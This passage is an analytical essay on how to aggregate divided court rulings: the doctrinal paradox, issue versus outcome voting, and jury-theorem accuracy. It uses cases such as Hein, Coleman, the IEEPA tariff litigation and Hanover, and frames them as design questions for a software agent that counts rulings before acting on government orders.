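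Cohen's main example is *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007). A 1968 case, *Flast v. Cohen*, had allowed taxpayers to challenge certain spending by Congress as an unconstitutional aid to religion. The taxpayers in *Hein* wanted to challenge spending by the executive branch. Four justices thought *Flast* was good law and covered the case. Three thought it was good law but did not cover executive spending. The other two saw no sensible distinction between the two kinds of spending, but thought *Flast* was wrong. So the justices agreed by 7 to 2 that *Flast* was good law, and by 6 to 3 that it covered executive spending if it was good law, but the taxpayers lost by 5 to 4.

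Cohen found eleven such cases in decisions before 2010. According to Friedman and Weymark, he searched a legal database for Supreme Court cases without a majority opinion, narrowed the list to those whose wording suggested that a justice had considered overruling a precedent, and read the remaining cases. They used a similar method for 2010 to 2018 and found nineteen cases without a majority opinion. One, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), was arguably a twelfth example.

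In *Coleman*, a state employee wanted to sue over a denial of sick leave. An earlier case, *Hibbs*, had allowed such suits over leave to care for relatives. By Friedman and Weymark's count, the justices thought *Hibbs* was good law by 7 to 2 and thought it applied by 5 to 4, but the employee lost by 5 to 4. The count on whether *Hibbs* applied depends on Justice Scalia, who rejected *Hibbs* and so did not need to say whether it covered sick leave. Friedman and Weymark infer from his other writings, especially his dislike of judicial discretion, that he would have said yes. If he would have said no, there is no paradox, because a majority would have thought *Hibbs* did not apply. Friedman and Weymark acknowledge this uncertainty, and an agent should likewise be reluctant to treat an inferred answer as a vote.

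Counting names in *Coleman* can also mislead. Justice Thomas joined the main opinion, which endorsed *Hibbs*, but wrote separately that *Hibbs* was wrongly decided. A program that counted only which justices joined which opinion would report that *Hibbs* was good law by 8 to 1.

Twelve cases in the Court's whole history is a small number, but it is not a good measure of how often the problem occurs. The searches covered only cases without a majority opinion, and a judge who has one sufficient reason to reject a claim often stays silent about the others. Mongin made the same complaint about earlier surveys of the doctrinal paradox, which did not separate cases where it was absent from cases where it was hard to see. (Silence can also be strategic.)

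Predictions of a paradox are no more reliable. Before the Court decided *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion case, Cohen described a possible but unlikely paradox in which five justices would uphold *Roe v. Wade*, seven would think it covered the Mississippi law, and six would still uphold that law. This required Justice Barrett to support *Roe*, but she joined four others in overruling it, and the paradox did not occur.

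### The tariff cases

The 2025–2026 litigation over President Trump's tariffs is a fuller test of how to read divided rulings, because it concerned an executive order and several courts ruled before one issued a controlling decision. Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. The courts had to decide whether the power to regulate importation includes the power to impose tariffs.

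By the end of August 2025, three courts had ruled against the president. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C. held that IEEPA gave him no power to impose tariffs and issued a preliminary injunction for two small businesses. The Court of International Trade, a specialized trial court in New York, ruled for another group of businesses and twelve states. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court above it, affirmed the relevant part of that ruling by a vote of 7 to 4.

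An agent that counted courts would have recorded a unanimous 3 to 0, but that tally amounted to one appellate ruling, on which the judges had split 7 to 4. The Federal Circuit was reviewing the trade court's decision, so those two rulings were not independent votes. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court later held that the trade court had exclusive jurisdiction over such challenges, and it ordered the Washington case dismissed. The Washington court's ruling therefore had no legal force, although it gave the same answer on tariffs as the Supreme Court.

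The seven judges in the Federal Circuit's majority also disagreed about how much to decide. The court held that IEEPA did not authorize these particular tariffs, which it described as "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", but it did not decide whether the statute authorizes any tariffs at all. Four of the seven concluded that it authorizes none. The four dissenters thought it authorized the tariffs in the case. On the broader question, the eleven judges therefore divided into four who said no, four who said yes and three who did not say. The agent gets 7 to 4 against any power to impose tariffs if it counts those three with the rest of the majority, and 7 to 4 in favor if it assumes that they would have allowed more modest tariffs.

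On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, but only parts of it had six votes.

| Part of the opinion | Subject | Justices in support |
|---|---|---|
| I | The tariffs and the lawsuits | 6 |
| II-A-1 | The Constitution gives the power to tax, including by tariffs, to Congress | 6 |
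| II-A-2 | The major questions doctrine | 3 |
| II-B | "Regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA do not cover tariffs | 6 |
| III | Closing summary | 3 |

The *major questions doctrine* requires the executive to point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough without it. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He thought that Congress had given clear authorization and that, in any event, the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

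An automated reader that searched the opinion for "we hold" would find the right answer in a passage that isn't binding. The sentence that begins "we hold that IEEPA does not authorize" the tariffs is in Part III, which has only three votes. The binding version is in Part II-B, where six justices wrote that the power to regulate importation does not include the power to impose tariffs.

The decision is not a doctrinal paradox, because a count of premises gives the same result as a count of verdicts. Either the ordinary meaning of the statute or the lack of the clear authorization that the doctrine demands would have been enough to defeat the tariffs. Six justices accepted the first ground and disagreed only about whether the second also applied. *Marks* is not needed because Part II-B has a majority of its own.

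Gorsuch's concurrence complicates this slightly, because he argued that Part II-B itself applies the major questions doctrine and that tariffs fit the ordinary meaning of "regulate". Kagan replied that she was not a convert to the doctrine. If the agent counts Gorsuch as relying on the doctrine alone, a majority of five justices still accepts the argument from ordinary meaning. If another of the six also depended on the doctrine, neither ground would have five votes and the case would begin to resemble *Tidewater*. That reading has little support, because Roberts's argument in Part II-B starts from how people and Congress ordinarily use "regulate", and Barrett regards the doctrine as a way to find a statute's most natural meaning.

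Three justices concluded that the major questions doctrine bars the tariffs, three concluded that it does not, and three found it unnecessary to decide. Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies and that it applies to the tariffs even though they involve foreign affairs, but he wrote this in Part II-A-2, which did not have a majority. A later court may find the argument persuasive, but *Learning Resources* does not require it to agree.

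The separate opinions matter more when the next order differs from the one the Court ruled on. Suppose the president tells an agent to impose import quotas under IEEPA. The six justices in the majority expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, so there is no holding on quotas. But Kagan gave quotas as an example of what fits the statute, and Kavanaugh treated them as a common way to regulate imports. Six justices, three from each side of the result, have therefore said something favorable about quotas. Under the American convention, that does not amount to a precedent, but it helps an agent predict what the Court would do.

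### An order that one justice supported

In August 2025, the Supreme Court issued an order that only one of its members supported in full. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had terminated many medical research grants and issued internal guidance against funding certain subjects. A trial court set aside both actions, and the government asked the justices for a *stay*, which suspends a ruling during an appeal.

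In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), four justices would have suspended both the ruling on the grants and the ruling on the guidance, and four would have suspended neither (SCOTUSblog case page). Barrett would have suspended only the ruling on the grants. Each part of her position won 5 to 4, so it became the Court's order.

By the first section's formula, when two proposals each win five votes out of nine, at least one justice must support both. In the NIH case, exactly one did. If the justices had voted between the combined order and all the alternatives together, it would have lost 8 to 1.

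This is the pattern of the doctrinal paradox, but the order contains no contradiction, because the justices were answering two separate requests and the government could comply with both answers. The agent should therefore treat a two-part order as two conclusions. If it records one verdict for the whole case, it will have to name one side the winner, although five of the nine justices thought that side should not win outright.

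The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) suspended the trial court's ruling on the grants because that court lacked jurisdiction over them under the statute the challengers had used. The order decided which court can hear the claim and left open whether the terminations were lawful. The order also dealt with NIH's guidance, and Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advised that NIH could not base further terminations on that guidance unless it won its appeal. An official who told an agent that the Supreme Court had approved the terminations would be wrong about the grants and might overlook the part of the order on the guidance.

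### Whether courts can keep both counts

Rich and Knowlton think that philosophers have misunderstood courts, and that courts do not face the discursive dilemma in the same way as other groups. If a city council finds by majority that each of the two conditions for closing a road is met, and then votes not to close it, it has to give up one of its majority judgments. A court can keep all of them, because the majority on the result decides what happens to the parties and the majorities on the issues guide later cases.

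This is a largely accurate description of what courts publish. A legislature enacts one text, and the amendments that failed have no legal force. A court's separate opinions stay in the record, and lawyers planning for the next case often care more about them than about who won. Rich and Knowlton acknowledge that publishing separate opinions is a design choice, since Italian courts do not publish their judges' disagreements. The practice also reduces clarity.

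A second case raises a problem for this argument. Suppose three judges on a single court voted as in the freeze order table and struck down the order, and later courts treat the majority view on each issue as precedent. The government then issues an identical order against another group, with identical notice. A trial judge who follows the precedents must accept that a statute allows the freeze and that the notice was good, and so must uphold the second order even though the higher court struck down the first. If the second group appeals to the same three judges, they will strike the order down again.

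Keeping both counts has moved the contradiction from a single case to the relation between two cases, and left a trial judge to deal with it. The problem would be worse in *Tidewater*, where the Canadian practice would create two precedents, one that the District is not a "State" and one that Congress cannot rely on its power over the District. Together they imply that the law is invalid, but the Court upheld it.

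Rich and Knowlton concede that on one reading the court has still acted irrationally, because its majority conclusion does not follow from its majority premises. They reply that this is less of a problem for courts, since each answer has its own effect. That reply is most convincing when later cases differ from the first. If the next freeze raises only the question of notice, a majority view on notice is useful and creates no contradiction.

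Their explanation also depends on precedent, which applies one court's reasons to later cases but does not turn a majority of separate courts into a rule. An agent that combines rulings from coordinate courts should store both counts, but it still has to decide whether to freeze the accounts.

### How to code what each court decided

The agent needs to code each premise as *accepted*, *rejected* or *undecided*. The last code will be common because courts rarely answer every question. A court that upholds the freeze order has to find both that a statute allows it and that the group had notice, while a court that strikes it down can stop once either condition fails. Gaps in the table will therefore come mostly from courts that ruled against the order.

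Suppose Court 2 had ruled only that there was no notice, and Court 3 only that there was no statute.

| | A: a statute allows the freeze | B: the group had notice | Is the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | accepted | accepted | yes |
| Court 2 | undecided | rejected | no |
| Court 3 | rejected | undecided | no |

If the agent treats silence as acceptance, each premise passes by 2 to 1 and the premise-based rule gives "lawful". If it treats silence as rejection, each premise fails by 2 to 1 and the rule gives "unlawful". If it ignores the gaps, each premise is tied at 1 to 1 and the rule gives no answer. The doctrinal paradox appears only under the first treatment. The courts' rulings are the same in all three, so a designer who chose a default for missing entries would have decided the case.

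Most entries follow from a few rules, which are this reference's own proposal.

| What the agent finds in the ruling | Code |
|---|---|
| A majority answers the question, and the result depends on the answer | accepted or rejected |
| The court assumes an answer for the sake of argument | undecided |
| The court does not reach the question or calls it unnecessary | undecided |
| Judges support the result, but no answer to the question has a majority | undecided |
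| The court dismisses the case for lack of jurisdiction | undecided on every premise and on lawfulness |
| A higher court has reversed or vacated the ruling | remove the ruling from the count |

When a court's judges disagree, the agent should first apply these codes to each judge. It should read the separate opinions as well as the list of who joined the main one, or it will make the mistake about Thomas in *Coleman*. Where *Marks* governs, only the judges who supported the result can contribute to the court's entry. The dissenters' views belong in a separate column, for use in predictions.

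When the agent reads a single judge's opinion, it may deduce a finding that the judge left unstated. If a judge accepts the two-part test, finds that a statute allows the freeze and still holds the order unlawful, the judge must have rejected the other part, notice. The same kind of deduction fails for a court with several judges. In *Tidewater*, the Court upheld the law even though no majority accepted either of the two arguments for it.

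When counting across courts, the safest method is to check whether the silent courts could change the result. A premise is settled as accepted if more than half of all the courts accept it, settled as rejected if more than half reject it, and open otherwise. Both premises in the table above are open. By the same test, the question of whether IEEPA allows any tariffs is open among the Federal Circuit's eleven judges, because only four judges took each side and six are needed.

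A verdict can be settled even when one premise is still open. If two of three courts find that there was no notice, the order fails the two-part test even if none of them has addressed the statute. When the verdict depends on a missing answer, the agent can estimate that answer, as Friedman and Weymark did for Scalia, but it should report the estimate and the reasons for it separately from the courts' findings.

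## Counting conclusions or counting premises

Once the agent has coded what each court decided, it can compute both counts, but it needs a rule for cases where they disagree. Legal writers usually call the conclusion-based rule *outcome voting* and the premise-based rule *issue voting*, and have argued over the choice since about 1990, mostly for judges on a single court. Their arguments are easier to weigh when we know how the choice affects the order. Under a purely conjunctive or purely disjunctive test, the two rules can disagree in only one direction.

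### Which way the rules can disagree

Suppose every court answers yes or no on every premise and applies the same conjunctive test, under which the order is lawful if and only if every premise holds. If more than half of the courts hold the order lawful, those courts all accept every premise. Each premise therefore has a majority, and the premise-based rule also gives "lawful".

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) express this with fractions in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*. Let x be the share of courts that accept both A and B, y the share that accept only A, and z the share that accept only B. For the order to be carried out, the conclusion-based rule requires x > ½, while the premise-based rule requires x + y > ½ and x + z > ½. The first condition implies the other two, but the reverse does not hold. In the freeze order case, x, y and z are each one third,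 so both sums are two thirds although x is below one half. When the rules disagree about a conjunctive test, the premise-based rule therefore always leads to carrying out the order and the conclusion-based rule to refusing it.

The proof fails if the courts apply different tests. If two of the three courts thought a statute was enough without notice, they could both find that the group had no notice and still uphold the order, which would give a majority for "lawful" and a majority against B.

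The direction reverses under a disjunctive test. Suppose notice is no longer in dispute and either of two statutes is enough to authorize the freeze.

| | Does the banking statute allow it? | Does the emergency statute allow it? | Is the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Court 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Court 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 |

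Here the premise count favors refusing, and the conclusion count favors carrying out the order. Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, illustrates the logic with an appeal against a judgment for the plaintiff. The appeals court must reverse if the plaintiff sued too late or if the defendant is immune. Equivalently, it must affirm if and only if the plaintiff sued in time and the defendant is not immune. In the same way, the freeze is unlawful if and only if neither the banking statute nor the emergency statute allows it. Because this test for "unlawful" is conjunctive, a majority for "unlawful" guarantees a majority against each statute, so the two counts can disagree only in the way the table shows.

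A designer therefore cannot make an agent cautious by using the same rule for every order. For some orders, which rule is stricter even depends on how the courts disagree. Suppose a freeze needs notice and either of two statutes. Counting premises is more permissive than counting conclusions when the courts split over whether notice or a statute is missing, and stricter when they split over which statute applies.

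Extra conditions can widen the gap between the two counts. If the third condition is that an emergency exists, the earlier case of five courts and three conditions looks like this.

| | Statute | Notice | Emergency | Is the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Court 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Court 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Court 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
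| Majority | yes, 4 to 1 | yes, 4 to 1 | yes, 4 to 1 | no, 3 to 2 |

If there were a fourth condition that only Court 2 rejected, every condition would still pass by 4 to 1, but the order would fail by 4 to 1. With a fifth condition that only Court 1 rejected, all five courts would hold the order unlawful and the premise-based rule would still give "lawful". Three courts and three conditions are enough for this, if each court rejects a different condition. It cannot happen with two conditions. If x is the share of courts that accept both conditions, y the share that accept only the first, and z the share that accept only the second, then both conditions pass when x + y and x + z are each above one half. In that case 2x + y + z is above 1, and since x + y + z is at most 1, x must be above zero. At least one court therefore accepts both conditions and upholds the order.

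The gap grows quickly with the number of conditions. With three courts and two conditions, the premise-based rule gives "lawful" on 16 profiles, six of which are the clashes counted earlier. With three conditions, it gives "lawful" on 64 profiles, of which 42 are clashes, and with four, on 256, of which 210 are clashes. (As before, these are counts of patterns, not probabilities.) A premise count in favor of an order with many conditions is therefore weak evidence that most courts would uphold it.

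An agent that counts conclusions can still count the wrong one. Dorf on Law's *Prop 8 and the Issue/Outcome Voting Problem* (2010) describes a hypothetical split among three federal appeals judges over Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, which a trial court had struck down. One judge thinks the court has jurisdiction over the appeal and the ban is invalid. Another thinks the court lacks jurisdiction but the ban is valid. The third thinks the court has jurisdiction and the ban is valid. The trial court's ruling survives by 2 to 1, although two of the three judges think the ban is valid. An agent that recorded only which side won would report a majority against the ban. It should count the judges' answers on whether the ban or the order is lawful.

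### The case for counting premises

Pettit bases his argument for counting premises on what a group owes the people it acts against. As Kornhauser and Sager describe his view in their 2004 article, a group may impose something on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to principles that require it, and only if the members had a proper opportunity to contest those principles. The outcome is justified because it follows from the principles. On this view, a court that strikes down the freeze order by counting conclusions would struggle to explain to the government what was wrong with the order. It could not point to the statute or to the notice, because a majority found nothing wrong with either.

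Lawyers have more practical reasons for counting premises. In *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy*, Post and Salop (1996) restate their charge that counting conclusions gives limited guidance and makes the law incoherent and path-dependent. *Path dependence* means that the result depends on the order in which questions reach the court. Suppose the three judges in the freeze order table sit on one court and follow its precedents. If the court hears a case about the statute first and then a case about notice, it accepts each premise by 2 to 1, and a later freeze that depends on both is lawful. If both questions arrive in one case, counting conclusions makes the freeze unlawful. Counting premises makes it lawful either way.

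Judge Thomas Ambro of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit acted on such reasons in *Hanover 3201 Realty v. Village Supermarkets* (2015). Hanover had agreed to build a supermarket for the Wegmans chain. Village, which owned a nearby competitor, filed a series of challenges to Hanover's permits, and Hanover sued it under antitrust law. The suit could continue only if Hanover had standing and Village's filings fell outside the immunity that protects people who petition the government.

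| | Does Hanover have standing? | Are the filings outside the immunity? | Own view: can the suit continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ambro | no | yes | no |
| Greenberg | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

Ambro treated his colleagues' majority on standing as binding on him and voted to let the suit continue. He argued that courts publish reasons to show that their decisions are not arbitrary, so the reasons should support the result. Otherwise, he asked, why not issue orders without reasons? Greenberg replied in dissent that a panel should reach the result that follows from its members' independent views, and that two out of three is a majority. David Post, who had championed issue voting with Salop, describes the case in *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. He knew of no other case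 in which judges had argued the point so openly.

Rogers opposes counting premises but provides one of the better illustrations of what it can achieve. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), a federal labor agency had ordered an employer to give unions a list of its workers' names and addresses. The agency relied on a general rule from one of its earlier decisions. The Supreme Court would overturn the order only if the agency had made that rule improperly and this flaw invalidated the order. By Rogers's count, six justices thought the rule was improperly made and five thought such a flaw would invalidate the order. Only two thought both, so the order stood by 7 to 2, whereas counting premises would have overturned it.

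Rogers then imagines two more cases. In one, everyone agrees that the agency made its rule improperly, and only the effect of the flaw is in dispute. The same justices would overturn that order by 5 to 4. In the other, everyone agrees that a flaw would be fatal, and they would overturn the order by 6 to 3. No justice would think the Court had decided all three cases correctly. Under a premise count, the Court would overturn all three orders, and the two justices who accepted both premises could endorse every result.

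Kornhauser and Sager object that a single premise-by-premise vote cannot provide this kind of consistency. Suppose a legislature holds a proper vote on A before each of two laws, and passes one that makes sense only if A is true and a later one that makes sense only if A is false. It can cite a majority for the premises of each law, but a critic who objects to both will get contradictory answers. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that anyone who demands reasons for single decisions must also demand that the reasons stay the same over time, and they doubt that a legislature could or should work that way. Courts can meet this demand more easily because they follow precedent. An agent would need something similar, such as a record of the premises it has treated as settled and a policy for reopening one when a new ruling changes the majority.

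### The case for counting conclusions

Rogers defends the older practice, in which each judge votes for the result of her own analysis. He looked for Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have changed the result by deferring to a majority on one issue, and found about 150. Before 1989, justices had voted against their own analysis in only six cases.

Five of the six were special because the justices had three results to choose from and none had a majority. In *Maryland Casualty Co. v. Cushing* (1954), four justices wanted to dismiss claims brought under state law, four wanted to let them go ahead, and one wanted to delay them until a related federal proceeding ended. The four who favored dismissal accepted the delay so that the Court could issue a judgment. If an agent asks courts a question with more than two answers, such as whether an order is lawful, unlawful or lawful after a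 month's notice, a conclusion count may likewise produce no majority.

In the sixth case, from 1971, two justices thought the Court had no jurisdiction but still voted on the merits. Rogers considers the case a mistake. His search was prompted by *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), which concerned whether a company could make a state share the cost of cleaning up pollution.

| | Does the statute allow suits against states? | May Congress allow them? | Own view: can the state be liable? |
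|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | yes | yes |
| White | no | yes | no |
| Scalia | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 5 to 4 | yes, 5 to 4 | no, 5 to 4 |

White spent six pages arguing that the statute did not allow the suit. He then accepted the majority's contrary view and voted to hold the state liable, which decided the case. Scalia had also lost on one of the two issues, but he voted according to his own analysis. Neither justice explained why his method was right. In a follow-up article, *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, Rogers (1996) says the arbitrariness worried him. A court that publishes opinions claims to decide by reasons, and an unexplained switch of method undermines that claim.

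The 150 cases show what the justices usually do, but they are weaker evidence of what judges should do, because many of the justices may never have noticed that they had a choice. Post and Salop also argue for premise counting as a settled practice, which would answer the complaint about unexplained switches.

Rogers's reply to the analogy with precedent is stronger. He argues that none of the reasons a judge has for following earlier decisions requires her to accept her colleagues' majority on an issue within a single case. Nobody has relied on a majority that formed the same day, and there is no earlier case whose treatment this one should match. The judge saves no work, because she has to analyze the issue to discover that she disagrees. Following precedent also draws on the wisdom of many courts over many years, which colleagues who hear the same case at the same time cannot offer.

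Another argument for counting conclusions is that people can agree firmly on a result without agreeing on why. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a group divided equally into three camps over a proposal to ease restrictions on abortion. One camp supports the proposal because of gender equality, another because of personal autonomy, and the third opposes it. Each reason loses by two thirds to one third, but two thirds of the group support the change. The supporters may be much surer that the restrictions are unjust than of any principle that explains why. Kornhauser and Sager think this shared conviction can itself be the group's reason. They deny that justification always runs from general principles to particular results, since a person who is sure of a result may revise the principle.

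The example applies only partly to courts. The camps are free to choose what counts as a reason, whereas legal doctrine determines which questions a court must answer, as Kornhauser and Sager acknowledge. A judge who is certain that the freeze is unlawful but cannot say whether the statute or the notice is at fault has not finished her work. Still, the example does explain why Court 2 and Court 3 can both be confident that the order is unlawful although neither accepts the other's ground.

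In their 2004 article, Kornhauser and Sager also question the ideal behind the premise-based rule. Dworkin's ideal of *integrity* requires a political community to act on coherent principles, as a single reasonable person would. In a paradoxical case, a group can have coherent majority views about its reasons or follow the majority view about the outcome, but not both. They infer that wanting a group to behave like one person is not enough to determine which count to use, so Pettit needs a further argument for putting reasons first.

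List and Pettit replied in *On the many as one* (2005). They accept a number of these claims but think that Kornhauser and Sager miss important detail and do not treat the problem in full generality. They separate what the demand for integrity consists of, where it arises, and whether public bodies should have to meet it. They observe that nobody expects the buyers and sellers in a market to form one coherent mind, but that it is fair to ask whether a legislature or a court should. After this exchange, both sides still have to say what kind of body is deciding before saying how to count its votes.

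The simplest argument for counting conclusions is that an official who follows the premise count may have to enforce an order that most judges consider unlawful. In the freeze order case, only one of the three judges approved the freeze. With three conditions, an order could pass the premise count without any judge approving it. Supporters of premise counting can reply that counting conclusions has its own problem under a disjunctive test, where the official enforces an order even though no single argument for it has majority support. But in that case, most judges still believe the order is lawful.

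### A vote on the method

Kornhauser and Sager think neither rule is right for every case. In their 1993 article, they propose that judges who notice a paradox should discuss it and then take a *metavote*, a vote on which method to use. The judges should consider whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more, whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, and how the choice affects the management of lower courts and of the court itself.

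A metavote could produce the same result as counting conclusions. In the freeze order case, the judge who thinks the order lawful prevails if the court counts premises, and the other two prevail if it counts conclusions. If all three vote for the method that produces their preferred verdict, conclusion counting wins by 2 to 1 and the order falls. The same happens whenever the two methods conflict and judges vote this way, because the majority on the verdict is also a majority for counting conclusions. The metavote adds something only if some judges care about the method itself, apart from the verdict it produces. Ambro did, since he chose a method that defeated the side he thought should win. Fuentes also endorsed issue voting, and Post remarked that the panel had in effect adopted it by 2 to 1.

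Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, agrees that the method should depend on the case but finds three faults in the metavote. It gives special treatment to some subjects of litigation, it does not address the possibility that judges will disagree about the method as sharply as about the case, and the factors they are supposed to weigh make such disagreements more likely. Nash's alternative treats all subjects alike, relies more on bright lines, and includes a way to settle disputes about the method. Ambro's opinion in *Hanover* offers one possible bright line, which is to count issue by issue when each issue could have been appealed separately if the rules allowed appeals before the end of a case. This would at least stop the result from depending on whether two questions arrived together.

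Nash's criticism applies more strongly to software. A designer who told an agent to weigh the seriousness of the consequences and then pick a method would let it pick the method that produced the verdict it already favored. If the method is to vary by case, it should depend on facts the designer can specify before any court rules, such as whether the test is conjunctive and whether the order burdens someone.

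### When the courts never sat together

All of these arguments concern judges who decide as one body. Kornhauser (2015), in *Deciding Together*, distinguishes courts by how much their judges decide jointly. The judges of France's Cour de cassation, the highest court for private law, issue one unsigned opinion, so they must find reasons they can all accept. English courts traditionally work *seriatim*: each judge gives her own reasons, and the court as a body endorses a result but no reasons. American courts combine the two. Their judges vote on the result, then try to find reasons that a majority can share.

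Coordinate courts are closest to the English model, but they share even less than an English panel does, because they do not decide a result together. This removes several of the reasons for counting premises. Ambro yielded to his colleagues because the three of them had to act as a court, but courts in different regions have no such duty to each other. They also do not deliberate together, so a premise count would have no joint deliberation to protect. The argument about path dependence does not apply as it stands, because one court's finding on the statute does not bind the others when they consider the issue of notice.

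Separate courts are also less likely to supply the answers that a premise count needs. Nash opens with an invented appeal in which a defendant argues that the trial judge should have excluded his confession. Judge Carne thinks the trial judge was right to admit it, but adds that if admitting it had been an error, the error would have been harmful. That second answer creates the majority for reversing the conviction on a premise count. Colleagues on a panel can ask Judge Carne about a question that his own reasoning doesn't require him to answer, but an agent reading Court 3's published ruling can't ask the court.

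Some of the case against premise counting disappears too. Rogers's main complaint was that judges were voting against their own reasoning, but an agent can add up findings without asking any judge to do so. His appeal to the practice of the Supreme Court has no direct authority over an agent either, although it matters for prediction. If the agent is trying to predict how a higher court would rule, and judges on that court share the views of the three courts below, the usual practice is to count conclusions. Smith (1996), in *Appellate Court Voting Rules*, an introduction to a set of articles on the debate, calls outcome voting the traditional practice and issue voting the proposed change. *Union Gas* and *Hanover* are reminders that one judge can upset such a prediction by switching methods. (Whether the traditional count is also more likely to be correct is a separate question.)

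Pettit's demand for reasons applies here to the government rather than the courts. Three unconnected courts have made no joint commitment, so it makes little sense to ask them for a joint justification, but the government is about to freeze someone's money and owes an explanation. As Kornhauser and Sager report it, the demand is a condition on imposing something. It can therefore rule out a freeze whose premises lack majority support, but it does not oblige anyone to carry out a freeze whose premises have it. So when two of three courts hold the order unlawful under a conjunctive test, an agent that refuses to carry it out is consistent with both Pettit's condition and the verdicts.

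The disjunctive case is harder. Two courts uphold the freeze, one under the banking statute and one under the emergency statute, and a higher court with the same division of views would probably uphold it too, as the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Tidewater*. But the government could not name a statute that most courts think authorizes the freeze. A designer who wants both majority approval and a majority-backed reason before the agent burdens anyone can require both counts to favor the order. This amounts to using the stricter rule for each test, which is counting conclusions under a conjunctive test and counting premises under a disjunctive one. The drawback is that the agent will refuse some orders that most courts have upheld.

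The argument for counting premises that holds up best is consistency, because the agent will handle many orders and people will compare its decisions. Suppose it counts conclusions and receives two more freeze orders. The first relies on the same statute as the original order, but everyone agrees that the government gave proper notice. The second uses the same disputed form of notice, but everyone agrees that a statute applies. If the courts keep to their views, the agent should carry out both orders by 2 to 1. Yet it refused the original order, even though it accepts the same statute in the first new case and the same form of notice in the second. None of the three courts would agree with all three decisions.

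An official would find this pattern strange, but he could predict it from the table of rulings and use the table to work out how to get the original order carried out. If the government sends the group a new notice in a form that Court 2 accepts, Courts 1 and 2 would both find the freeze lawful, and the two counts would agree. The agent can explain this when it refuses. Sending a new notice should take little effort, but it may give the group time to move the money before the freeze.

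## Which count is right more often

If rulings are evidence about what the law requires, one way to choose between the two counts is to ask which is more accurate. The usual starting point is Condorcet's *jury theorem*, which assumes that each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and that the members' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) applies this model to connected questions, building on two 2001 papers by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz.

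In the extended model, each authority judges each premise correctly with probability p. Being right about A does not change an authority's chance of being right about B, and no authority's answers depend on another's. The model also assumes that each premise has a correct answer, which some lawyers would deny for the hardest cases.

### Three authorities

Let p be 0.7. All three authorities are right about a given premise with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right about that premise with probability 0.784.

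Suppose first that the freeze order is lawful, so both premises are true. The premise-based rule gives the right answer if both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615. Under the conclusion-based rule, an authority votes "lawful" only if it gets both premises right, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. This rule gives the right answer if at least two of the three authorities vote "lawful", which has probability 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³ = 0.485.

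Now suppose a statute allows the freeze but the group had no notice. The premise-based rule fails only if the majority is right about the statute and wrong about the notice, with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169. A single authority makes the same pair of judgments with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a majority votes "lawful", and the conclusion-based rule fails, with probability 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ = 0.114. If both premises are false, the error rates are 0.216² = 0.047 for the premise-based rule and 3 × 0.09² × 0.91 + 0.09³ = 0.023 for the conclusion-based rule.

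| The truth about the order | Premise count is right | Conclusion count is right | The counts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 61.5% | 48.5% | 13.0% |
| One premise fails | 83.1% | 88.6% | 5.6% |
| Both premises fail | 95.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% |

With three authorities, neither rule is always better. A system that counts premises refuses 38.5 percent of lawful orders, compared with 51.5 percent for one that counts conclusions. But when one premise fails, the system that counts premises wrongly carries out 16.9 percent of the orders, compared with 11.4 percent for the other. A designer should prefer to count conclusions if they think wrongful obedience is much worse than wrongful refusal, and premises if they think the opposite.

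How often each count is right overall depends on the share of orders that are lawful. If each premise is as likely to be true as false, the premise count is right 80.7 percent of the time and the conclusion count 80.9 percent. Governments presumably issue lawful orders more often than this assumption implies. If every unlawful order failed on exactly one premise, the premise count would be right more often than the conclusion count whenever more than 30 percent of orders were lawful.

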